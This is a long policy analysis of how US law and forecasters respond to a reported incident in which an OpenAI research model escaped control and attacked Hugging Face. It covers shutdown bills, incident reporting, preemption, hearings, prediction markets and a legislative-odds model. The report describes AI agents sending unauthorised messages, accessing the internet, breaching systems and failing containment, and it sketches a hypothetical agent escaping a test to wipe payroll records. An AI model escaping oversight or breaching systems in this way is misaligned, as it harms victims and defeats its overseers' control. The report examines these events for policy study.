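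A second doubt arises because the text covers only systems offered to others. The research model that led the attack had no outside customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, had customers but came out in mid-2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, the year that would have counted. If regulators judged each model separately, neither would have been covered. The text allows but does not require them to treat OpenAI's products as one system and then apply the duties to all the company's expensive models, including internal ones. CISA could settle the question by rule, since it would have the power to revise the definitions every year.

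Even if the law had applied, its reporting duty would have added little. OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, and it publicly admitted its role one day after making the connection.

### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied

The FRONTIER Act fits the incident better if the research model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has said only that the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The bill lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident and does not exclude tests from that category. It also expressly covers models that a company uses only internally.

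The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline might have mattered most in late May. The 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the unauthorised messages and internet access counted as a loss of control, the government should have received a report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have said that the team had seen a technical fault instead. It is also unclear whether one team's knowledge would count as the company's. An official who received such a report would still have had to recognise its importance, which OpenAI's own security leaders failed to do in July.

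Neither bill would have guaranteed that the public found out about the incident. Companies would report incidents to the government in confidence, and the annual summaries under the FRONTIER Act would leave out company names. Breach-notification laws, which began in California, instead require a company to tell the people affected.

### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the act's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors from it. Their attorneys general could request the federal incident reports and sue developers for penalties.

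On paper, the federal duties would be stricter than California's in several ways. For example, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. But states could not later add stronger duties on the same subjects, and the preemption clause has no expiry date. The June draft would have preempted state laws for only three years and still met strong opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for AI regulation into a ceiling. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, in almost equal numbers from each party, asked Congress to remove preemption.

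Carson supported the Kill Switch Act, which does not preempt state AI laws. Its only effect on state law would be to exempt confidential information that companies submit under the Act from state open-records laws.

### Arguments over a shutdown power

Supporters of a kill switch think companies should have to prove before an emergency that they can stop a dangerous system. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no current law guarantees this. Moran presented the bill as a way to preserve human control without stopping AI development.

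The second argument is that the government already shuts models down and should do so under proper rules. In a commentary on the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objected that officials were relying on powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. It wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible. Both bills would provide the statutory process Anthropic asked for in June, although the FRONTIER Act sets more conditions before an order becomes final.

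TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a forced shutdown could disrupt businesses that depend on these models. A hospital or bank could lose a system it uses every day because of an incident elsewhere. Lieu's bill partly addresses this problem by requiring regulators to consider the effect on critical infrastructure. Before shutting a system off completely, they must also consider slowing it down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

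Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, drew a different lesson. Delangue argued that companies should solve safety problems openly and that every defender should have broad access to AI. When the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, but the incident does show that rules requiring companies to restrict their models could slow down defenders too.

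OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. A shutdown order works best on a model that runs on its developer's computers. Once people download a model, its developer cannot switch off their copies, so the bills would not cover every source of the danger.

### Senate bills and the September hearing

By September, senators had many AI proposals but no plan to pass one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described Kennedy's proposal, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and a plan from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). None of the three had a timetable for a vote. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers, including some meant to help the industry grow.

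President Trump's opposition to regulation was a major obstacle to legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The approaching elections were another. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September Congress had almost no chance left to act before the vote. The Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, and neither the Stop Rogue AI Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act has become law.

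The incident was publicly examined most fully at the hearing on 30 September. Hawley, a Republican, chaired it and said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted AI developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that victims could already sue for negligence or under product-liability law, but that he expected years of confusing rulings. Criminal laws are harder to apply because they usually require proof that a person intended the act. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it was not careless.

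Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. A liability law would do little about this, because people cannot sue over an attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face could not identify the model until OpenAI came forward. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development as well as after its release. The FRONTIER Act's continuous assessments come closest to what he recommended.

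Other senators asked whether new rules would help China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, thought slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not do the same. Joni Ernst, a Republican, also opposed a pause but wanted stronger safeguards. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. The concern about China is a stronger objection to a ban on superintelligence than to a duty to report an incident within 72 hours, which would take little time away from research. Continuous outside assessment would be more burdensome, and an emergency order could halt a project for months. Senators worried about China could therefore still support much of what the bills propose.

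### Lawsuits, agencies and Anthropic's disclosures

The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, sued OpenAI in a California court. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access law and asks the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It does not seek damages, and a win would bind only OpenAI. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit", although it accepts that the breach was serious.

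In October Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its own models. This made it harder to treat the problem as one company's mistake and supported Kim's concern about incidents that outsiders never hear about. The disclosure also showed that some information will come out without a federal law. But a voluntary system depends on each company to decide what is worth reporting, and OpenAI's experience in May shows how easily staff can miss an important sign.

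The executive branch responded without new legislation. A White House task force demanded reporting from AI developers, and in October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA issued guidance. Guidance can change what careful companies do, and courts may later use it to judge whether a company was negligent, but it does not normally bind private companies. Neither the demand nor the guidance counts as an oversight law, so the lag continues.

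### A disclosure scandal with few victims

The incident is AI's closest equivalent so far to the historical disclosure scandals. It exposed a danger inside a company that the public could not see, and demands for reform followed within days. Earlier AI scandals mostly concerned what people did with AI products or how chatbots behaved toward users, but here the developer had lost control of its own models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack.

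The incident was still a near miss in terms of harm, though, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". The attackers took limited private data from one company. No injuries have been reported, so newspapers had no victims to photograph, as they had in the thalidomide near miss.

Three Mile Island is a better comparison, because both sides also took that accident as support for what they already believed. After the Hugging Face incident, safety groups saw a need for shutdown powers, while Delangue saw proof that defenders need open access to AI. In 1979 the House rejected limits on reactor development but accepted a duty to report, and Congress could do the same for AI.

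After 21 July, OpenAI published much of the damaging material itself, including the missed warning in May. This also weakened the scandal, because it left less for an inquiry like Pecora's to uncover. Evidence that senior staff had understood the warning would make the scandal much more serious, but nothing published so far shows that they did.

### The bills after the November elections

The Democrats' victory in both chambers strengthened the sponsors of both House bills but made the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause harder to keep. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI plan rather than Trahan's agreement with Obernolte. On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest leadership post. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu would accept federal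 standards that override weaker state laws, but not ones that prevent states from going further. He is also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

Trahan moved in the same direction the day after Lieu's election, with a new summary of the FRONTIER Act in which the bill would preempt only state laws that offer less protection than it does. By the end of November Trahan had not published a revised bill. The change would answer the objection from state legislators, but companies would lose the single national standard that gives many of them a reason to support federal law. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI, and may not want to give up so much of it.

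Both bills are still in committee. The Kill Switch Act is with the House Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had recorded no further action as of September. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame duck session. Attaching it to a must-pass bill would be the simplest route.

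If the bills lapse on 3 January, their sponsors can reintroduce them, and Democratic leaders will decide which ones reach the floor. The sponsors will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough support to override a veto.

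## What forecasters, markets and commentators expect

Five days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident, forecasters put the chance of a binding federal AI safety measure by the end of 2026 at about one in five. Other forecasters, asked earlier that summer, thought AI would more likely than not cause a serious disaster by 2050. Past cases provide little evidence on either question, because none was an AI disaster and only one AI scandal has led to a federal statute.

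### The chance of a serious AI disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The superforecasters earned that name by making unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments on world politics.

One question in the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035 and a one in four chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of about 31% by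 2035 and 16% by 2031, though these are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions.

Fifty deaths is a plausible threshold for a disaster that changes the law. The contaminated injections of 2012 killed at least 64 people, and Congress acted within 14 months. The financial threshold is much higher, so a $20 billion cyberattack that killed nobody would not count, although it would surely lead to demands for legislation. The panel's figures therefore probably understate the chance of an event big enough to make lawmakers consider AI law.

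Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. If an AI error blacked out a city, legislators would have to decide whether to regulate the AI developer, the electricity company or both.

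The panel also estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and the European Commission's new powers under the AI Act. Others thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate the use of AI rather than its release.

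The Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models on 12 June, two days after the survey closed. The institute did not count this, because its question concerned initial release and both models were already on the market. It said it would watch OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* was broader. It included models already released, so it would have counted the June order if the order had applied to one of those companies. In June, traders put the chance of a legally required restriction before 2027 at 40%, but only five people had traded.

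### What would count as an AI safety law

People on the prediction market Polymarket trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. Manifold works similarly but uses play money. Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates rather than running a market. All three have asked whether the United States would adopt an AI safety law in 2026, but their definitions of such a law differ.

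Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces Polymarket's rule. The market pays out if, by 31 December 2026, a bill becomes law that forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems, limits how developers train them, bars them from certain uses, or requires human oversight. Metaculus also counts executive orders. Its rule, reproduced in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, requires the law or order to impose a new safety duty, such as risk assessment or incident reporting, on a private developer or user of AI. The duty must apply because of a model's general capabilities, not because of a particular use or audience.

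The table applies the two rules to some possible measures. The answers are a reading of the rules, not decisions by the platforms.

| Measure adopted in 2026 | Polymarket | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Statute making developers of the most capable models able to shut them down | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Statute making those developers report incidents, and nothing else | Probably does not | Counts |
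| Statute banning AI companions for minors | Probably counts | Does not |
| Executive order imposing safety tests on the most capable models | Does not | Counts |

### Prices in 2026

Polymarket's price for the U.S. enacting an AI safety bill before 2027 fell from 30% on 18 May (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*) to 9% on 3 June (ClearMarket, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*). A few small trades may have caused the fall, rather than the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered on 2 June, because the two sites' figures for total trading differ by only about $1,000. Open orders on 18 May were worth $1,900. By June, 597 traders had exchanged roughly $100,000, very little for a question about national law. Both prices predate the Hugging Face incident.

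The one in five estimate comes from Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which stood at 21% on 26 July with 820 forecasters. Manifold's matching market had been at 26% in May, when the White House was reportedly considering mandatory vetting of new models. The incident evidently did not persuade forecasters that a binding measure was likely that year. The 21% must include some chance of an executive order, which needs no votes in Congress, so the chance of a statute alone was lower. By 6 December less than four weeks were left in the year, so the July figure is too old to use as a current estimate.

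The Manifold market *Federal AI preemption passes by Jan* gave a 24% chance in March that Congress would expressly override state AI laws by the end of its term on 3 January 2027. An override would count even if it were narrow or part of a law that also regulates AI, so the FRONTIER Act as introduced would qualify.

Legal commentators were doubtful too. LawAI called the June draft that became that bill the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but expected opposition from both parties and thought it might not pass soon. It also wanted Congress to change the draft, preferring narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

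### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts that Congress would not pass AI legislation have been right so far. Polymarket ran the same question for 2025, and Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that it resolved No. About 500 traders had exchanged $110,000, and Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025* shows No last trading at 99.9 cents. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, which required binding rules aimed specifically at AI, also resolved No, with a final forecast of a 1% chance of enactment. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) resolved No as well.

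These results are less impressive than they look. A forecast of 1% just before a deadline takes no foresight. Congress also passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, but RAND's question had excluded it in advance because it regulates the publication of images rather than AI systems. Anyone using these results as a base rate would wrongly conclude that Congress never responds to AI scandals, even though it responded to one that year.

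Very small markets can be misleading. In mid-December 2025, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, which had four traders, still gave a 34% chance of a national AI safety law by 1 January. It also gave a 69% chance of a law by 2029 but 66% by 2030, which is impossible because a later deadline can't lower the chance.

Forecasters were less alert to what the executive branch could do without Congress. On Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), the forecast that the government would limit foreign access to generative AI services before 2026 had fallen to 1.9% by October 2025. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) gave a 10% chance of such a veto before 2028. By the end of June 2026, officials had blocked foreigners from using two models, and OpenAI was waiting for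 approval to release a third. Anyone relying on the forecasts would have been badly surprised, although the first may well have been right about its deadline and the second concerned a formal power that the government still lacks.

The chances look better over a longer period. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), a page about the failed moratorium on state laws, also listed a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. That figure dates from September 2025, before the export controls, the Hugging Face incident and the Democrats' election victory.

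### The 2023 workshop

Few forecasters have estimated how much a disaster would change the chance of a law. Participants did so at a two-day workshop that Metaculus held in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks. About 20 people took part, some of them experienced forecasters and others specialists in AI or policy. Metaculus reported their median estimates as a 30% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, and a 10% chance if none did.

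Expressing this effect in odds makes it easier to apply elsewhere. Participants thought a catastrophe would raise the chance from 10% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9, from 0.11 (1 to 9) to 0.43 (3 to 7). The same ratio would raise a 2% chance to only about 7%, because a disaster cannot do much for a policy that almost nobody supports. The ratio should not be applied to the 31% two-year rate for scandals since 2000, because that rate covers only cases where a scandal has already occurred.

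The United States did not limit training compute by 2025 and has not done so since. This barely tests the estimate, because participants thought the absence of a limit was the likelier result with or without a moderate catastrophe. It is also debatable whether such a catastrophe had happened. The definition required only a disaster that led a senior official from one of five major powers to express concern publicly, a standard so loose that participants gave it an 80% chance of being met by 2030.

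They also gave too low a probability, 15%, that the government would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023 without a catastrophe to prompt it, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned against treating the results as authoritative. The ratio also looks high compared with the results of Hail and colleagues. They associated repeated scandals with a six-point increase on a base of 21%, which multiplies the odds of new regulation by only about 1.4. An AI catastrophe would presumably matter more than a typical corporate scandal, so the true figure could lie between the two, but neither source is enough to determine where.

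### Whether a disaster would lead to good law

The workshop's participants repeatedly argued that a warning shot, a harmful event short of a global catastrophe, would win support for policies that seemed too extreme when they met. Some members of the 2026 expert panel doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of the world's population, partly because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

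Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, are much less hopeful. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would probably misread such an event. In their view, an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive would come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could treat the attack as a reason to go faster. They could say that the danger was bad people with AI and that they must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

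The essay adds that warnings tend to arrive gradually. A model's first escape attempt in a laboratory is easy to dismiss as artificial, and later attempts are no longer news. Even an enormous shock may not produce the obvious reform. After Covid-19, governments did not agree to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident is a possible, still disputed, cause of the pandemic.

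The response to the Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. Members of Congress responded with bills that concern control of AI models, not only the people who misuse them. But Hugging Face's chief executive concluded that defenders need wider access to AI, and other companies could make the same argument after a worse attack. Research on American gun laws after mass shootings also suggests that a disaster can strengthen whoever already has influence.

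Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a disaster could help people who have prepared for it. They point out that officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of September 2001 to justify a war, although Iraq had largely no connection to the attacks. This is close to Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the proposal that is ready when a disaster strikes would address the real danger.

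There is also a case for acting before a disaster. An AI that escaped human control would endanger legislators themselves, which most corporate scandals did not, and governments recognized the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. California, New York and the EU have already regulated frontier AI developers without a disaster. But those laws mainly require disclosure and risk management, and precedents for halting a profitable technology before it has visibly hurt anyone are much harder to find.

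### When disasters have led to treaties

National law may not be enough if companies can train dangerous models elsewhere. The most encouraging precedent for an international agreement is the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. It was also a disclosure scandal, because Soviet officials said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and lawyers to draft the texts, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

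The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island produced no treaty, because it did little harm and none of it abroad. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. By then the Chernobyl conventions had filled the most obvious gaps in international law, and most of the contamination on land was in Japan.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, also depended on preparation. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, but manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. The discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 made the problem urgent. Governments signed the treaty in 1987, helped by a United Nations body that had done the preparatory work and by the chemical company DuPont, which had developed substitutes it could sell.

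Covid-19 did far more damage than any of these events, but countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The text they adopted in 2025 has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not join. Governments had a suitable institution in the World Health Organization, but they disagreed about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

These cases are famous rather than representative, so they cannot be used to estimate a probability. They do suggest that severity matters less than whether the cause is clear, whether the harm crosses borders, and whether governments have an institution they trust and a remedy they can accept. AI has no equivalent of the atomic energy agency. The source of an AI disaster may also be harder to trace than radiation, as Hugging Face's difficulty in identifying its attacker suggests. Participants in the 2023 workshop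 gave only a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 letting each country see the other's large training runs.

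## A forecast by type of AI incident

If an AI agent does serious damage in early 2027 without killing anyone, there is about a 30% chance that Congress passes an oversight law in response within two years. The chance is about 55% for an event that kills many people and about 15% for the exposure of a secret government programme. These figures are the historical rate after five adjustments. Most of the adjustments are partly guesswork, so they are listed separately below to let readers substitute their own values.

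Each figure is conditional on the incident reaching the front pages and leading to at least one congressional hearing. A statute counts only if it puts a new duty on the kind of organisation exposed and addresses the conduct that came to light. The assumed trigger date is in the first half of 2027, so President Trump and a Democratic Congress would hold office for nearly all of the two years.

### The starting rate and five adjustments

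Of the 13 American scandals since 2000, one led to a federal law within a year, four within two years and six within four. Those rates are too high because the list leaves out forgotten scandals that led to no law. Few scandals big enough for a front page and a hearing are completely forgotten, so adding four seems fair. With 17 scandals, the rates fall to 6%, 24% and 35%.

Each adjustment multiplies the odds, which are the chance of a law divided by the chance of none. A rate of 4 in 17 means odds of 4 to 13, or 0.31.

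Congress acted within two years in two of the three federal cases with a pending bill, and in seven of the 17 without one. The odds of action were 2.9 times higher with a bill, but three cases are too few to support so large a figure. The forecast therefore multiplies the odds by 2 where a bill fits the incident closely and by 1.5 where it fits loosely. There are many AI bills, and Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were already pressing leaders for a vote on theirs in September.

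Visible victims raised the odds of a new law by a factor of 2.25. Three of the five cases with visible victims produced a law, compared with six in 15. All five involved medicines, so this forecast uses the full factor only for AI incidents that cause mass deaths, and a factor of 1.5 for those with fewer victims.

The AI industry is less hostile to regulation than most industries have been after a scandal. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) describes the biggest AI companies as clamouring for regulation. But Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, says technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). If he is right, that influence is more likely to weaken a law than to prevent one. The multiplier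 is 1.2 where leading developers could accept a bill and 0.8 where powerful opponents would fight it.

The president is the main obstacle. President Ford opposed a criminal ban on foreign bribery, which helped delay the 1970s law until after he left office. When the White House announced an agreement with AI companies in September, the vice-president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the veto multiplier is 0.6 for rules on frontier developers and 1 for laws that protect children.

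States can reduce the pressure on Congress to act, as they did after Equifax and Cambridge Analytica. That lowers the odds of a federal law by up to a fifth, depending on how much of the problem a state can handle.

| Type of incident | Bill or deadline | Victims | Opposition | Veto | States | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a hidden danger | 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Agent causes damage, no deaths | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.30 |
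| Many deaths or huge losses | 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.05 |
| Secret government use | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Harm to children or consumers | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.92 |

### A worked example

Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and wipes the records of a large payroll company. Two million people get paid late, but nobody is hurt.

The starting odds are 0.31. Several bills already deal with loss of control, which doubles the odds to 0.62. There are no injured victims, which leaves the odds unchanged. Some developers would accept a federal law, which raises the odds to 0.74, but the risk of a veto lowers them to 0.44. States have their own reporting laws but cannot easily police an attack that crosses state lines, so those laws reduce the odds by only a tenth, to 0.40, or a 29% chance.

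The same multipliers raise the one-year rate from 6% to 7%. Over four years the risk of a veto matters less, because a new president takes office in January 2029. Moving the veto multiplier halfway to 1 gives a four-year chance of 49%.

The range comes from varying the two least certain inputs. The starting rate would be 15% with 13 forgotten failures instead of four, and 31% with none. The veto multiplier could also be a third lower or 50% higher. The least favourable combination gives 14% and the most favourable gives 46%.

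The next table shows the results of the same method for all five types of incident, rounded to the nearest five points. No multiplier for a veto goes above 1.

| Type of incident | Within one year | Within two years | Two-year range | Within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a hidden danger | 5% | 20% | 10–35% | 40% |
| Agent causes damage, no deaths | 5% | 30% | 15–45% | 50% |
| Many deaths or huge losses | 20% | 55% | 35–65% | 70% |
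| Secret government use | 5% | 15% | 5–30% | 35% |
| Harm to children or consumers | 10% | 35% | 20–45% | 50% |

Existing forecasts are a rough check on these numbers. In July, Metaculus users gave a 21% chance of a binding measure by the end of 2026. That is well above the one-year figure here for most incidents, but their question counted executive orders. An older Metaculus forecast gave a 35% chance of compulsory safety checks by January 2029, and it also counted orders and agency rules. That forecast did not depend on a new incident, which suggests that the 30% given here for the period after an incident is not too high.

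In the table of multipliers, the odds of a law are about 3.1 times as high after mass deaths as after an incident in which an AI agent hurts nobody. This ratio is between the 3.9 from the 2023 forecasting workshop and the 1.4 implied by Hail and colleagues' study of corporate scandals. Of the three recent scandals involving children that are at least two years old (Haugen's disclosures, the chatbot suicides and sexual deepfakes), only sexual deepfakes led to a federal law.

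### A leak showing that a developer hid a danger

Leaked messages might show that a company's managers knew a model could help build a weapon and released it anyway. The closest cases are Haugen's disclosures, which produced no federal law, and the Vioxx emails, which came out alongside evidence of heart attacks. The Enron scandal did lead to a federal law, but Congress passed the stricter bill only after WorldCom collapsed too. The forecast should therefore be much higher than 20% if actual harm followed within months of a leak.

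California would probably legislate first, because it can amend SB 53, its law on frontier AI developers, in a single session. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission could demand documents even sooner. In Congress, the obvious remedies would be whistleblower protection and a duty for executives to certify safety reports. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act already included whistleblower protections, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026).

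Such a law would probably stay in place, since no company wants to campaign for the right to silence its staff. Its enforcement is less certain, because a missing safety report would be as hard for outsiders to notice as a missing drug-trial result.

Congress has lately been willing to question AI executives about what they knew. In early December, members of both chambers confronted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips allegedly diverted to China, and Huang said he had not known about it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That scandal is more likely to produce export rules than oversight of AI models, and hearings on it may draw attention away from AI safety.

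### An AI agent that causes damage without deaths

The Hugging Face incident belongs in this category and has a little under a 30% chance of leading to a law by July 2028. That figure should not be added to the chance that a later incident leads to a law, because one law could address both incidents. The best historical comparison is Three Mile Island, after which the House accepted a reporting requirement but not limits on reactors.

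The White House would almost certainly act first. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). After another incident, officials could tighten the pledges within days, and opponents of a statute could then argue that the problem was already being dealt with.

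LawAI (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced failures to contain AI agents in the weeks around OpenAI's admission. Mackenzie Arnold, who leads LawAI's American policy work, concluded that voluntary reporting was not enough and called for compulsory reporting and a power to investigate. A federal law would most likely start with those two measures and add outside testing. It would be hard to repeal, but it could easily be neglected because it would depend on a Commerce Department office whose leaders the president appoints.

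### Many deaths or very large losses

Congress acted within two years of both the contaminated injections of 2012 and the financial crisis of 2008. After an AI event on either scale, legislators would have victims to name and several bills to choose from. The 55% forecast applies to an event that causes mass deaths. If the event caused financial losses but no deaths, removing the multiplier for victims would lower the forecast to about 36%.

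The estimate is not higher because blame could be hard to assign. If criminals used a model to attack a water system, the developer would blame the criminals and the utility's poor security, much as Purdue blamed people who abused OxyContin. Congress might then toughen criminal law or fund cyber defence, neither of which would count as oversight of AI developers.

The president or the commerce secretary would act within hours or days, probably by cutting off the model with an emergency order like the one Anthropic received in June. Congress would then consider making that power permanent and requiring testing before release. A law passed almost unanimously would start out strong, but the banking rules of 2010 show how soon an industry can win exemptions once public anger fades. A requirement for approval before release would be the part most likely to last.

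Of the incident types, this one is the most likely to produce a law if it happens, but it is probably too unlikely to happen to be the main route to one. Forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, or roughly 3% a year. With a 55% chance that the event would lead to a federal law, this adds less than two percentage points a year to the overall chance of one.

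### Secret government use of AI on citizens

A leak might show that a federal agency was using AI to read Americans' messages and score them as threats. All three large surveillance scandals since 1974 ended in a statute, but only Snowden's did so within two years, and barely. Given that record, the four-year figure of 35% is probably too low.

Regulators would be reluctant to act first, because the exposed agency would belong to the same administration. A congressional investigation or a lawsuit would more likely come first. Democratic committee chairs could start hearings in the first week, but the president could classify the evidence and veto any resulting bill. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which produced the most useful report on Snowden's disclosures, no longer has enough members to vote.

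The best opportunity to pass a new rule on AI analysis would be the renewal of Section 702, the lapsed foreign-surveillance power whose remaining court approval runs out in March 2027. Congress could make the rule a condition of renewal. The rule would probably require court orders or reports to Congress, and might also give the exposed programme a legal basis, as happened in 2008. A requirement for court orders would last longest. A president could weaken any new watchdog by leaving its seats empty.

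States could restrict their own police but not federal agencies. The European Union could do little either, since its data protection law does not cover national security.

### Harm to children or consumers

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which took 16 months, shows that Congress and this president can agree on a law to protect children from AI. Several more bills are ready. The bipartisan SAFE KIDS Act, for example, would address children's emotional dependence on chatbots and the use of their personal data, according to *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, from Senator John Curtis's office.

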